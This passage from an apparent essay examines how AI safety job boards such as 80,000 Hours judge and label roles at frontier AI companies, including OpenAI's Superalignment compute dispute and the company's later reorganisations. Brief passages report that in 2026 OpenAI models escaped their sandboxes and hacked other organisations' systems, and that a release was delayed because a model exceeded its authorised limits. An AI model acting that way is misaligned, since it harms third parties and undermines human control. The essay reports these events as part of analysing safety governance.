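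Barnes offers some support from his experience running the job board. Asked why applicants struggle to find jobs while employers struggle to find people, he said that applicants often have great credentials but don't quite fit the role. Many of these jobs need particular skills and detailed knowledge of AI safety or effective altruism.

This partly reconciles Barnes's view with JackM's. A frontier company can probably find another excellent programmer quite easily, so a job that mainly needs general machine learning skill may fit the first column of the table. The company may have much more trouble finding a second person who can build a convincing test for a model that hides its aims. But Todd and Barnes were giving general impressions of hiring, and neither compared the first and second choices for safety jobs at Anthropic or OpenAI.

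The runner-up's next job is just as uncertain. Barnes added that an organisation may want more work done on a problem but not have enough managers to take on more people. Arden Koehler, who interviewed Todd, imagined a case with only 100 good opportunities, where whoever took the last one would leave the runner-up with nothing comparable to do. Todd agreed that this would make the person hired more replaceable, but said the runner-up could still earn money and donate some of it.

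Even a runner-up who finds a worthwhile job may not help with the same problem. According to *replaceability with differing priorities*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who takes a job that others could do about as well may mostly be advancing the priorities of the people they displace. A candidate who cares only about AI risk might see no value in a runner-up's move into global health. At a frontier company, the runner-up might instead join a product team, and the estimated value of their work there could be negative.

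Todd concluded that replaceability is usually a small correction. He thought uncertainty about the organisation's impact, the candidate's fit and the career capital they would gain mattered more than a possible 50% reduction. That seems right for someone choosing between very different careers, but it is less convincing for someone choosing between two good safety jobs, where a factor of two could change the answer.

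### Can the test define a safety role?

If the definition included the counterfactual, the job in the table might count as a safety role when the runner-up was weak and stop counting when a stronger person applied. As more people wanted to do safety work, fewer jobs would count as safety roles. A capabilities job could also qualify. If a careful engineer would do 10 units of harm in the job and a reckless one 12, hiring the careful engineer would prevent 2 units of harm, but the job is still to make models more powerful.

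A better case for using the test in a definition is that a job board may know what usually happens in a type of role, even though it can't know each reader's rivals. Koehler suggested that the main thing to avoid may be a job that someone who didn't care about impact could do just as well. A board could apply this to whole categories of role by asking how much the results depend on having someone who understands the risk. A role deciding which caveats go into a safety report might pass easily, while a programming role maintaining the report's web page might not. This version depends on the role and its usual applicants, so the result wouldn't change with each new applicant.

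Judging security roles by what would happen if someone else were hired would give odd results. A commercially minded engineer might protect model weights just as well as one worried about AI risk, and the work would still reduce the danger of theft. 80,000 Hours is right to treat that as safety work. But the test does show that a worried reader without unusual security skills may have something better to do.

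The counterfactual is therefore more useful for ranking one person's options than for defining a safety role. Job boards could still use the category version to decide which safety roles to highlight, but they would need to be careful with the estimates, because 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor.

### Who needs the advertisement?

A board's own impact depends instead on what readers would do if it left a vacancy out. In the 2024 discussion, a commenter called Elizabeth asked who would do good work in an OpenAI safety role but would get the job only because 80,000 Hours had listed it. She imagined two readers. Alice has never thought of working at OpenAI until she sees the listing. Elizabeth took this as a sign that Alice wouldn't contribute much to safety, since OpenAI is the most publicised AI company in the world. Bob knows about the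 company but can't decide whether to apply. The listing might persuade him, mainly because being on a trusted board makes the job look good.

Elizabeth left security jobs out of the objection because a skilled security engineer might not think of applying to OpenAI. Raemon expected safety researchers with a chance of doing well there to know former employees already, and so to have little need for a job advertisement. JackM disagreed, arguing that someone who wanted to stop OpenAI from destroying the world was just the sort of person who would read the 80,000 Hours job board.

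Jeff Kaufman largely accepted Elizabeth's point, though he otherwise defended listing impactful jobs at badly behaved employers. He wasn't convinced that seeing OpenAI's safety positions on the board would change anyone's plans for the better, and he didn't object to dropping them. He also saw little harm in keeping them, unless many readers were newcomers who ignored the warnings. Barnes defended the value of the jobs and changed the board's disclaimers, but in that discussion he didn't identify the reader Elizabeth was asking about.

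She has a strong point about well-known research jobs, but people can know about a company without knowing about its vacancies. Anthropic has advertised for a manager of policy on chemical weapons and explosives, and a chemist could have used Claude for years without suspecting that such a job existed. OpenAI has hundreds of vacancies, so it is easy to miss a suitable one, and a board that has already filtered out the sales jobs saves people time. A listing therefore probably does the most good for unusual safety roles and the least for the famous alignment teams.

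Bob's case is harder because a nudge could help or harm. Suppose a listing persuades 20 people to apply who otherwise wouldn't have, and the company hires 1 in 100 such applicants. On average, the listing produces 0.2 extra hires. If each extra hire adds 5 units of good, as with the weak runner-up, the listing is worth 1 unit, and if each adds 1, it is worth 0.2. If Raemon is right that the typical extra hire does slight harm, the listing does slight harm too. These figures don't include the time rejected applicants spend applying.

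A board could learn more about this by asking the people it places whether they would have found the vacancy and applied without the listing. 80,000 Hours has surveyed employers to estimate how many people its board has placed, but a simple count of hires who used the board would include some who would have applied anyway. Companies could help too. When 80,000 Hours cut back its OpenAI listings in June 2024, OpenAI could have checked whether it received fewer good applicants for the jobs no longer listed.

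Raemon thought the 80,000 Hours board was probably the largest source of effective altruist talent for such companies, but that the best candidates didn't need it. Both can be true if the board mainly brings in people who are less prepared to resist the company's influence. In that case, a high placement count would be concerning, and 80,000 Hours would need to know how those employees fared after they joined.

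## Whether the safety team can act independently

A good researcher can join a real safety team, do the work better than the runner-up would have, and still achieve little if the company withholds computing power or ignores the results. A team's independence is the extent to which it can set its agenda, keep its resources, publish findings and stop a release despite commercial pressure. It is always a matter of degree, because no team inside a company is fully independent of the people who fund it.

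Outsiders can check some parts of a team's independence much better than others.

| What to check | What outsiders can see | What mostly only insiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Job titles, leaked memos | Whether the team's boss wins arguments |
| Control of the agenda | Research plans, job advertisements | Who approves projects and reassigns people |
| Guaranteed computing power and staff | Public promises, vacancies | What the team asked for and what it got |
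| Freedom to publish | Papers and reports | What the company held back or softened |
| Power to delay a release | Release policies, announced delays | Who decided, and whether they overruled anyone |
| Protection for dissent | Public resignations, leaked exit terms | What happens to people who object and stay |

### What boards and critics ask for

Neither 80,000 Hours nor the other boards include any of these six checks in their published criteria for listing a role. Barnes's condition that a team should keep publishing safety research comes closest, but a team's output is only indirect evidence of what it is free to say. He also accepted in 2024 that OpenAI's safety teams might have limited resources, but still expected them to work on their stated goals.

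In its advice to individuals, 80,000 Hours tells readers to look for costly signs of a company's intentions, such as big expenditures and corporate deals, and not to rely on company statements or employees' opinions. It says most employees will be honest, but companies tend to employ people who believe in their decisions. It also recommends AI Lab Watch, a website that scores companies on their safety practices, including their internal governance. This advice helps someone judge a company, but a company could spend heavily on safety and still give one of its safety teams very little say.

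In the 2024 argument over OpenAI's listings, critics focused on computing power and dissent. One commenter thought a listing implied that a newcomer could do the job well, and said new researchers would be surprised to learn that their predecessors hadn't received the resources they needed. The commenter added that a researcher without those resources would struggle even to build career capital.

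Elizabeth had questioned whether anyone needed the board to find OpenAI's safety jobs. She also thought a job board shouldn't host companies that had threatened to withhold pay their employees had already earned, as OpenAI had done to stop departing staff from criticising it. Jeff Kaufman agreed that this was terrible behaviour, but thought it had little to do with whether the work was impactful.

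Kaufman is right that a badly treated employee can still do valuable work. But an agreement not to criticise the company hides the evidence that outsiders need to judge whether the work is valuable. Raemon made this point about an earlier wave of safety researchers who left OpenAI. He guessed that most of them had signed such agreements, so he could infer very little from their silence.

### The Superalignment team

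OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known case of a company promising a safety team independence and failing to provide it. OpenAI launched the team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

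The computing power was essential because the team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a huge scale. To check that system, researchers would search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of it inside the model. They would also deliberately train some models to be misaligned, to test whether their methods detected it.

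OpenAI worded the promise loosely. It committed the computing power to aligning superintelligence and expected many teams to contribute, so it hadn't clearly promised all of it to this team. It also didn't say how it would spread the 20% over four years. Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) that, according to one person familiar with the team, its members never learned whether they would get 20% each year, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the fourth year. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its total later tripled, 5% of the original amount would be less than 2% of the new total.

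About half a dozen people told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20%. It got a share of a regular budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budget meetings, but executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

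The team also lost Sutskever, who Kahn's sources said had been its only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its computing power. He sat on OpenAI's board and voted in November 2023 to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five of the sources said the shortage of computing power got worse after the failed firing, though another said it had existed from the start.

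Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and would reassign them. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the company was folding the team into its broader research efforts. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by late August, including another cofounder, John Schulman.

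There is good evidence that the team was short of computing power. Leike complained about it under his own name, and five of Kahn's anonymous sources supported his account, though OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. It is less clear when the shortage began and how much the fight over Altman contributed to it.

The sources feared losing their jobs, their shares or both. OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back shares that former employees had already earned if they criticised it or even admitted that the clause existed. Altman said he hadn't known about the clause, that OpenAI had never used it to take anyone's shares, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

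### What an applicant would have seen in 2023

Anyone who applied the six checks in July 2023 would have thought the team was in an excellent position. The chief scientist led it and sat on the board. It had a published research plan, and OpenAI had promised to give it a fifth of the company's computing power and to share the results broadly. OpenAI also used the announcement to recruit, telling machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment that this was the time to switch.

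The team would even have passed Barnes's later check on publishing. In December 2023 it released a paper on using a less powerful model to control a more powerful one, and OpenAI closed the team about five months later. According to Kahn's source, a lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Outsiders reading the paper had no way of knowing which experiments the team had been unable to run.

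An applicant to a similar team would learn more from asking how much computing power the team used last quarter, and who can refuse its requests, than from a promise about the next four years. The applicant could also ask who would argue for the team if its leader left. The company might decline to answer, but finding out that a manager has never thought about the question would also be informative.

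The Superalignment team did study alignment, as OpenAI said it would, but without the computing resources it had been promised. Raemon thought the promise was close to a plain lie and showed that OpenAI's written statements, including its job advertisements, were worth little. That goes a bit too far, because the case is a strong reason to doubt what a company says it will give a team, but a weaker reason to doubt what it says the team works on.

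### Later changes at OpenAI

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety staff. In 2025 Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stepped down as head of its Preparedness team after less than a year and announced that he had become an intern on a team applying AI to healthcare.

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had reassigned the team's seven employees. The team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, whom Altman had announced in September 2024, became "chief futurist". The team was much smaller than Superalignment and had a vaguer purpose, so its closure is weak evidence about how OpenAI treats technical safety research.

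The change in July 2026 affected more people. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, which relied on reporting by Wired, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke was leaving after two years as head of Safety Systems, and Saachi Jain became its interim head.

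Outsiders can interpret the new reporting line in opposite ways. Perhaps research managers, who want more powerful models, now control the safety teams. But Glaese was already the head of alignment, as ThePrint noted in *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle* (2026), so perhaps someone who cares about safety has gained more power over research. To tell which is right, people would need to see what she does when a safety team wants to delay a project her researchers want to finish.

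Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that by mid-August Achiam had left too, along with the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. Axios also cited a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation. Around the same time, people discovered that those models had escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and hacked other organisations' systems.

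The timing doesn't show that the reorganisation caused the escapes, although it looks bad. The departures are also hard to interpret. One Axios source described the wider run of executive exits as a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. A resignation is much better evidence when the person explains it, as Leike did, than when outsiders only notice a changed job title.

The team a person joins may not last as long as their job. Barnes judges OpenAI's safety roles largely by their teams, so a reorganisation can make his judgement out of date a few months after the person starts. 80,000 Hours tells employees to notice if their role changes and no longer has the effect they wanted, and to act on it.

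### Three tests from 2026

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits. This is evidence that test results can reach people with the power to stop a launch, and that those people will sometimes act on them. OpenAI had merged safety and research about two months earlier, so a delay evidently doesn't require a separate reporting line for safety.

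A company's decision to hold back a release doesn't show that its safety team could have stopped the release on its own. Executives may have agreed at once, especially after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. They also had commercial reasons to agree, because a model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product and customers could sue over the damage. A better test of the team's power would be a case where it stopped a launch that executives wanted, but companies have little reason to publicise such disputes.

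Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. 80,000 Hours tells people to look for costly steps like this one, which took engineers away from building things to sell. That is six times as many people as OpenAI's Superalignment team had when the company closed it.

The move shows the power of Anthropic's management, which can presumably move the engineers back. It may have been partly an ordinary business decision, since reliability and privacy matter a lot to paying customers. To judge how independent Anthropic's safety teams are, an outsider would need to know whether the teams had asked for the engineers and whether they could keep them.

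Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside the companies could see things the public can't, including many of the facts in the right-hand column of the table. Safety staff might also find it easier to raise a concern if someone who didn't depend on their manager could confirm it.

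The pledges alone don't give an internal team any new power. Their value will depend on who chooses and pays the evaluators, what the evaluators can see, and whether they can publish critical findings without the company's permission. OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team included a specific number, but people still disagreed about what it meant. An applicant should give the pledges little weight until evaluators have reported something a company would have preferred to keep quiet.

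### Safety staff inside other teams

Some people who care about AI safety think a separate team is a bad idea. Shortly after OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, several AI safety experts told The Information that separating the team from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a problem all along, partly because separation can create an us-versus-them dynamic. On that view, folding the researchers into OpenAI's main research group could have helped them.

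Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended a similar approach in their reply to Leike. They wanted much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing and less on theories about how to make future models safe. They called for a "very tight feedback loop" and for harmony between safety and capabilities, according to Kahn.

There is a good practical case for placing safety researchers inside a training team. They can see a model while it is still easy to change, and their colleagues may be more willing to use a fix they helped develop. The researchers may also have to make fewer special requests for computing power, because their experiments are part of the company's main project. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a famous leader and its own agenda, but it still had to ask executives for computing power that other teams also wanted.

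Embedded staff risk gradually taking on the goals of the team around them. Barnes worried about safety work blending into product work. This could happen because a researcher whose manager has a launch date will tend to get credit for problems that can be fixed before that date. People on a product team also have little reason to spend two years on a danger that only a later model will pose.

Embedding safety researchers in other teams also makes it easier for a company to hide how little safety work it does. Outsiders noticed when 25 people lost their team, but they might never notice if 25 researchers across the company each spent a little less time on safety every month.

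The Information wrote that critics had good reason to be sceptical in OpenAI's case, because the new structure appeared to give Altman more direct power. He also joined a new committee that would advise the board on safety. Its four members made up half of that board, so the committee was hardly a separate check on it.

How independent a safety role should be probably depends on the job. Someone who trains AI agents to avoid dangerous mistakes, as on OpenAI's Agent Safety team, needs to work closely with the people who train the models, and could achieve very little from a separate department. Someone who tests whether a finished model is safe to release needs more distance, because sharing a manager and a deadline with the model's developers creates a conflict of interest. When a role is within a development team, a reviewer should therefore ask whether the employee will mainly fix problems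 or judge whether others have fixed them.

### How much a role depends on the company

Some jobs can do good even if the safety teams have no power. 80,000 Hours puts security work in this group, but not communications.

Suppose a company is reckless. If thieves copy its best model, a second reckless group will have a dangerous system, and it may have fewer safeguards and worse intentions. A security engineer who prevents the theft improves the situation, even though the company is as reckless as before. A communications employee at the same company makes things worse by doing the job well, because that helps the company attract customers, investors and political support.

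The argument doesn't prove that security work is always good. Keeping a model secret also protects the company's commercial lead over its competitors, and someone who thinks the company is the main danger will see less value in protecting its models from theft. But a person can distrust the company's managers and still believe that a stolen model would be harmful.

Most other safety roles depend on the company to some extent. An alignment researcher who publishes a useful method can help people at other companies and universities, so the work may still be useful even if the employer is a bad one. A researcher who tests OpenAI's models for deception depends more on OpenAI, because someone there has to act on the results or publish them. OpenAI's Safety Transparency Editor depends on it even more, since the launch team may control the final wording.

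80,000 Hours warns that an irresponsible company can make poor security and weak governance seem normal across the industry, though a responsible one can have the opposite effect. It thinks Anthropic's 2023 policy of tying its precautions to its models' abilities influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar systems. But it also expects the commercial pressure that all these companies face to make their behaviour more alike. An applicant who picks a company for its good record may find that the record gets worse.

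Job boards could require different evidence for different roles. A board could list a job protecting model weights at a company it distrusts, as long as the engineer would actually do that work. For a job testing models before release, it would also need some evidence that the company acts on bad results. When Barnes removed some of OpenAI's listings in 2024, he kept both its security jobs and its direct safety jobs. But his loss of confidence in the company was a much better reason to reconsider the safety jobs than the security jobs, because safety jobs depend far more on what OpenAI's managers choose to do.

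## What a listing tells the job seeker

Someone browsing a job board sees very little of the reasoning behind a listing. They see a job title, an employer, some labels, a short summary and perhaps a note about the company. From these they have to work out how strongly the board recommends the job, and why.

In its FAQ, 80,000 Hours tells readers to treat a listing as a "positive signal" and a missing role as a "neutral signal", and adds that there is a good chance their best option isn't on the board. Treating a missing role as neutral is sensible for most employers, because staff may never have seen the vacancy, but it is poor advice for frontier companies. 80,000 Hours excludes capabilities roles at those companies, so the absence of OpenAI's Synthetic RL jobs is a negative signal. If a safety role is missing, staff could have either rejected it or overlooked it.

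Some readers also seem to think less of a job if it isn't listed. In *Navigating Job Opportunities Beyond the 80k Job Board*, Bækkelie (2024) discussed how to overcome an "approval stamp" effect that may restrict people's career options. She had been a curator of the board, so she was well placed to notice the problem, but she was giving conference advice and not reporting a study.

### Labels, tags and sort order

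A listing's broadest label is its category. The *Opportunities Board* uses "AI safety & policy" for jobs as different as biosecurity testing and research on AI systems that improve themselves. A reader could take the label to mean that a job deals with safety, or that it makes the world safer on balance, which is a much stronger claim.

When Raemon called for dropping OpenAI from job boards on LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about AI, one participant gave a 55% chance that an OpenAI "safety" role had much to do with existential safety, but only perhaps a 25% chance that it produced more existential safety than existential harm. Another participant thought 55% was too low for roles clearly aimed at existential risk, and noted that OpenAI's advertisements for other kinds of safety work describe the work plainly.

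In July 2026, the *Opportunities Board* gave a safety oversight job at Google DeepMind two "routes to impact" tags, one for direct high impact and one for building career capital. It gave OpenAI's "Threat Modeler, Preparedness" job only the direct impact tag. Someone who models catastrophic risks at OpenAI would surely build career capital too, so a job can offer a benefit it isn't tagged for. Neither entry includes a reason for the difference in tags.

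An older version of the same board had a clearer rule. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Opportunities*, every listing had to lead to impact in at least two of four ways. The four included building skills and testing one's fit for a career path, so an internship could qualify without having any direct impact, but a reader who knew the rule could tell this from the tags.

80,000 Hours uses internal ratings to help order its list, but readers can't see them. A role rated 4 starts with five times the score of a role rated 0. It falls below a brand-new role rated 0 on its third working day under "Recent Ranked" and on its fifth under "Ranked". Even the "New" order uses ratings to arrange some of the roles published on the same day. Readers who want an order that doesn't depend on ratings can sort by closing date.

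80,000 Hours orders its listings partly by a hidden rating, which is the closest thing it has to a judgment of how good each job is. Using a hidden rating isn't sinister, since any list needs an order, but readers can infer the rating only roughly because a job's position also depends on the listing's age. The "highlighted" filter is more useful because it at least separates one group of roles from the rest.

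### Direct impact or career capital?

A job seeker needs to know why a board listed a role, because the reason affects what they should do in the job. Someone who takes a job for its direct impact should care about the results and may want to stay for years. Someone who takes it for career capital should check what they will learn and plan when to leave. If the board doesn't give its reason, a reader could stay for five years in a job that the board listed as two years of training.

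Yonatan Cale, a user of the 80,000 Hours job board, had assumed it was a list of high-impact jobs. When he learned that it also included jobs meant to build career capital, he ran a Twitter poll. He told voters there was no way to tell the two kinds apart, and asked whether they had known the board listed both and whether it was important. Of the 140 voters, 55% said they hadn't known and thought it was important. The other answers got about 15% each. If those were the three remaining combinations, about 70% of voters hadn't known.

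The poll is weak evidence about the board's readers as a whole. Cale aimed it at effective altruists on Twitter, and people chose whether to answer. He also worded the question as a criticism, which may have attracted people who shared his surprise. Still, around 77 respondents were both unaware and concerned, which is notable because followers of effective altruism probably know 80,000 Hours better than most of its readers do.

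80,000 Hours had told readers, in a large heading on the board, that it mixed roles listed for impact with roles listed for career capital. Staff said it wasn't feasible to show how much each reason applied to each role, because every role offers some of both. But they committed to highlighting the most promising organisations, explaining their reasons more clearly in the FAQ and linking to forum discussions of each employer. In September 2023, Cale wrote that changes to the board had mostly resolved his criticism.

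On 20 August 2026, he added that the board seemed misleading again. He didn't explain why, but the heading may have been part of the reason. Five days later, 80,000 Hours was introducing the jobs as "Handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems with your career", without mentioning that some roles are there mainly to build skills. Readers could remove many of those roles with a filter called "Exclude career development", but they wouldn't have much reason to look for it unless they already knew the board included such roles.

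The filter also can't fully separate the two kinds of role. In its FAQ, 80,000 Hours says that career capital is a main benefit of the roles it labels "Career development" and of junior roles that work directly on a problem. The board could therefore list a junior safety job at Anthropic mostly for its career capital without giving it that label.

The same FAQ's third reason for listing a job at a questionable organisation is the chance to improve the organisation. Cale had objected years earlier that the employer's advertisement wouldn't mention this reason, so a reader could take the job, do exactly what the employer wanted and never try to improve anything. He also doubted that people who had found 80,000 Hours through a search engine were the right ones to reform a harmful organisation.

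Barnes has made a similar assumption about readers. He said 80,000 Hours might list a role even if the average person hired for it would make the world worse, as long as it thought its own users would make the world better because of their background in effective altruism. He couldn't immediately think of an example. If it did list one, a reader without that background would need to know that the recommendation didn't apply to them.

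### The case for removing OpenAI

Raemon wanted 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI's jobs altogether instead of labelling them better. He had four main reasons:

- OpenAI had broken its promise of computing power to the Superalignment team.
- Its secret agreements with departing staff made it hard for outsiders to form an accurate view of the company.
- Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, had accused Sam Altman of misleading the board. She said its members learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had given them false information about safety processes several times.
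- Several former employees had said, in public or to Raemon privately, that OpenAI's safety culture wasn't on track to handle AGI.

The exit agreements are also a warning about how the company might treat a new employee. Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that safety staff had suffered substantial harm from working there. A job board that sends people to such an employer has a duty to warn them, even if the work is excellent.

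Raemon accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI, but he thought the question needed far more context than a job board could give. He didn't object to 80,000 Hours publishing long articles about whether to work at AI companies, although he disagreed with the one it had published. He thought OpenAI should now have to prove that good people could achieve something there. A new safety team or an apology from Altman wouldn't have convinced him, though Altman's departure would have made him reconsider.

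Barnes replied with the board's usual rule that it endorses roles, not organisations. Jeff Kaufman thought even "endorsement" was too strong. In his view, a board should list a job if it could be one of the best opportunities for the right person, given some plausible set of values and beliefs. Someone could support listing a job by that standard and still think most readers should avoid it.

This is a reasonable standard for an editor, but very few readers would guess it from a page of "handpicked" jobs. Raemon thought it was harmful to pressure people into avoiding every statement that others might read as an endorsement, but he wanted 80,000 Hours to treat the implied endorsement as a real downside of listing a job.

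Removing the jobs would have put little pressure on OpenAI. Another commenter doubted that anyone there would worry about the decision, and Raemon agreed that the job board had no bargaining power. He was more concerned about what readers would come to believe, so it matters whether 80,000 Hours could have corrected those beliefs without removing the jobs.

### Two sections or a rating agency

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who commented on Raemon's post, thought readers would inevitably take a listing as some endorsement of the employer. 80,000 Hours is known for helping people do good, and it approves of many of the organisations on its board. He suggested splitting the board into one section only for employers that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse and another for any role that might have an impact. He would have preferred to publish the second section under a different name.

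Kaufman suggested splitting the listings differently, in case many readers turned out to be newcomers who ignored disclaimers. By default, the board would show only jobs in which anyone hired could expect to have a large positive impact. Readers would click "show more" to see jobs that needed careful thought about the person and the role.

The two proposals would treat the same vacancy differently. Cotton-Barratt's first section depends on the employer, so a job protecting OpenAI's model weights would go in the second section however useful it was. Kaufman's split depends on the job, so the same job could be visible by default while a job testing OpenAI's models for deception was hidden until the reader clicked. Kaufman's version fits better with the principle of endorsing roles. Cotton-Barratt's is easier to run because staff would need to judge each employer only once.

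Probably Good already does something like Cotton-Barratt's version. In the comments on *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles* (Hasselblad, 2026), it said that readers can filter its board for "highlighted" organisations, where it is more confident in the expected impact. About 20% of its roles pass the filter. It also said that many people would be right to look beyond those roles after considering their own skills and what would happen without them. The filter is optional, as is the one at 80,000 Hours, so a casual visitor sees all the roles mixed together.

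Habryka wanted blunter descriptions instead of separate sections. He compared 80,000 Hours to a rating agency, which is useless if it can't give bad ratings. He noted that many people had trusted the effective altruism community's good opinion of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and said this trust had caused enormous harm. In his draft note on OpenAI, he compared working there to joining a tobacco company in the hope of making it less harmful, and explicitly advised against any job there outside safety and computer security.

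Cotton-Barratt largely agreed with the comparison to a rating agency, but he wanted the notes to be more courteous. He worried that harsh public language would escalate disputes. If 80,000 Hours told people to treat a company as hostile, the company might become suspicious of anyone who came through the job board. Habryka thought the job board should accept that risk and give its honest opinion.

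Their drafts ended up fairly close, but Rohin Shah, another commenter, noticed that one of Cotton-Barratt's paragraphs described the dangers of building AGI so generally that it could have applied just as well to Anthropic. A warning that general doesn't help job seekers choose between companies.

### How the warnings changed

80,000 Hours kept OpenAI on its job board and rewrote its note within days of Raemon's post and again a month later. It has since made its notes much harsher.

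| Date | Company | What 80,000 Hours told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Before 5 July 2024 | OpenAI | A "leading" company, "currently the subject of news stories" about its safety work |
| 5 July 2024 | OpenAI | It recommends specific positions, but not necessarily others |
| 8 August 2024 | OpenAI | It "posts" specific positions, and there are concerns about doing harm and about HR practices |
| January 2026 | Google DeepMind | A "leading" company, with considerations for and against working there |
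| 13 March 2026 | OpenAI | It recommends almost no roles, though safety and security work could be extremely important |
| 24 November 2026 | Anthropic | The frontier companies are "gambling with our future" |

The first note was so vague that a reader could have thought OpenAI was in the news for doing good safety work. In August 2024, Barnes replaced "leading" with "frontier" and "recommend" with "post", and he thanked the commenters for prompting him to think again. He kept the note short so people would read it. Neel Nanda, another commenter, liked the update but thought it linked to the wrong article about OpenAI's treatment of staff. The linked article was about agreements that stopped people talking to regulators, but Nanda would have warned a friend first about the threat to take back millions of dollars in shares.

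By 13 March 2026, 80,000 Hours was telling readers that it had concerns about OpenAI's safety record and did "not recommend almost any roles" there. It listed 30 OpenAI roles below this warning. The warning and the list are consistent if the 30 were exceptions among hundreds of vacancies, and 80,000 Hours added that it was confident in recommending safety and security roles. But a hurried reader could easily conclude that it had doubts about the 30 as well. 80,000 Hours also suggested that anyone with an offer from OpenAI consider contacting its advisers.

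80,000 Hours goes further in its Anthropic note of 24 November 2026. It argues that the frontier companies are racing towards AI that improves itself, and that people could rapidly lose control as a result. It asks for a confident case for a safety role's impact, tells readers to compare the role with their other options, and suggests consulting its own advisers. The note is headed "Our Take On This Organisation", so 80,000 Hours now gives its opinion of the employer as well as the role, which is close to what Habryka wanted.

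Shah's objection applies to this note too. The note criticizes frontier companies in general, so an applicant with offers from Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't use it to choose between them. 80,000 Hours may have added the same note to OpenAI's page since March.

80,000 Hours treated Google DeepMind much more gently. In the January 2026 copy of its page, it still called DeepMind a "leading" company and only pointed readers to a discussion of the arguments on both sides. Barnes had said in August 2024 that he was changing "considerations" to "concerns about doing harm" for all three companies, so the DeepMind wording is hard to explain. 80,000 Hours may well have changed it by November. If it hadn't, readers would have had good reason to think DeepMind was the safest choice, whether or not 80,000 Hours believed that.

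### Can a warning cancel an endorsement?

Elizabeth, the commenter who asked which readers needed the OpenAI listings, thought no disclaimer could work. The job would still be on a trusted board, and a warning might even make it look better, because readers could reason that 80,000 Hours would advertise a job at such a dangerous company only if the potential benefits were huge. The March note on OpenAI encourages this reasoning by pairing criticism of the company with the possibility that safety work there could be extremely important.

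The note is still accurate, since 80,000 Hours does think that some jobs at bad companies are valuable, and it would be strange to hide this. But an ambitious reader may remember "extremely important" and forget the rest. The Anthropic note is better in this respect because it gives readers something to do. Someone who has to explain their reasons to an adviser is more likely to notice weak ones than someone who has only read that the company is controversial.

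Job seekers also have to see the warning. In late July 2024, after the first rewrite, one reader complained that she couldn't find the disclaimer. She was only one person, but she was looking for it, and most people skim. Readers who find the job on the *Opportunities Board* may also miss it, because in November 2026 the board still had an OpenAI listing with no warning about the company.

Many job seekers may miss the notes on the 80,000 Hours site. According to Hasselblad, 48% of visitors to the Opportunities Board weren't using other popular boards to find roles in effective altruism. The board had about 7,900 visitors a month by July 2026, so if the 48% still held, about 3,800 a month wouldn't see the notes. The figure for OpenAI jobs must be much lower, since many visitors want internships or work on other problems.

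The people who could get these jobs may not need the warning. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought most people with a decent chance of getting a safety research job at OpenAI already knew about the company's troubles. Another replied that people might know there had been some drama without knowing the details. The second view seems more likely to be true of security engineers and policy specialists, who may have had little contact with the AI safety community.

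Other material on the same page can also weaken a warning. 80,000 Hours' Anthropic page links to podcast interviews with three people at the company, including its head of training. In 2024, commenters disagreed about whether such interviews promote the employer. One thought they inevitably made people want to work there. Another thought listeners would only conclude that the guest was interesting, and wanted more OpenAI employees to discuss their views in public. A third worried that companies could control the message more easily because 80,000 Hours let guests see the questions beforehand and remove answers they didn't like.

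The company notes also link to the 80,000 Hours career review for more detail. In early September 2026, 80,000 Hours still described the leading companies there "as of summer 2024". Anyone who followed the link from the November warning to learn what had gone wrong at Anthropic would probably have found an older, milder account.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of how readers understand these listings. Cotton-Barratt said he would accept the board's approach if a survey found that fewer than 10% of people browsing it thought 80,000 Hours was endorsing the employers, but that this result would surprise him. Cale's poll was about career capital, not employers. When the Opportunities Board surveyed its users, 36 of 45 said they would be very disappointed to lose it, but people can value a board while misunderstanding what it recommends.

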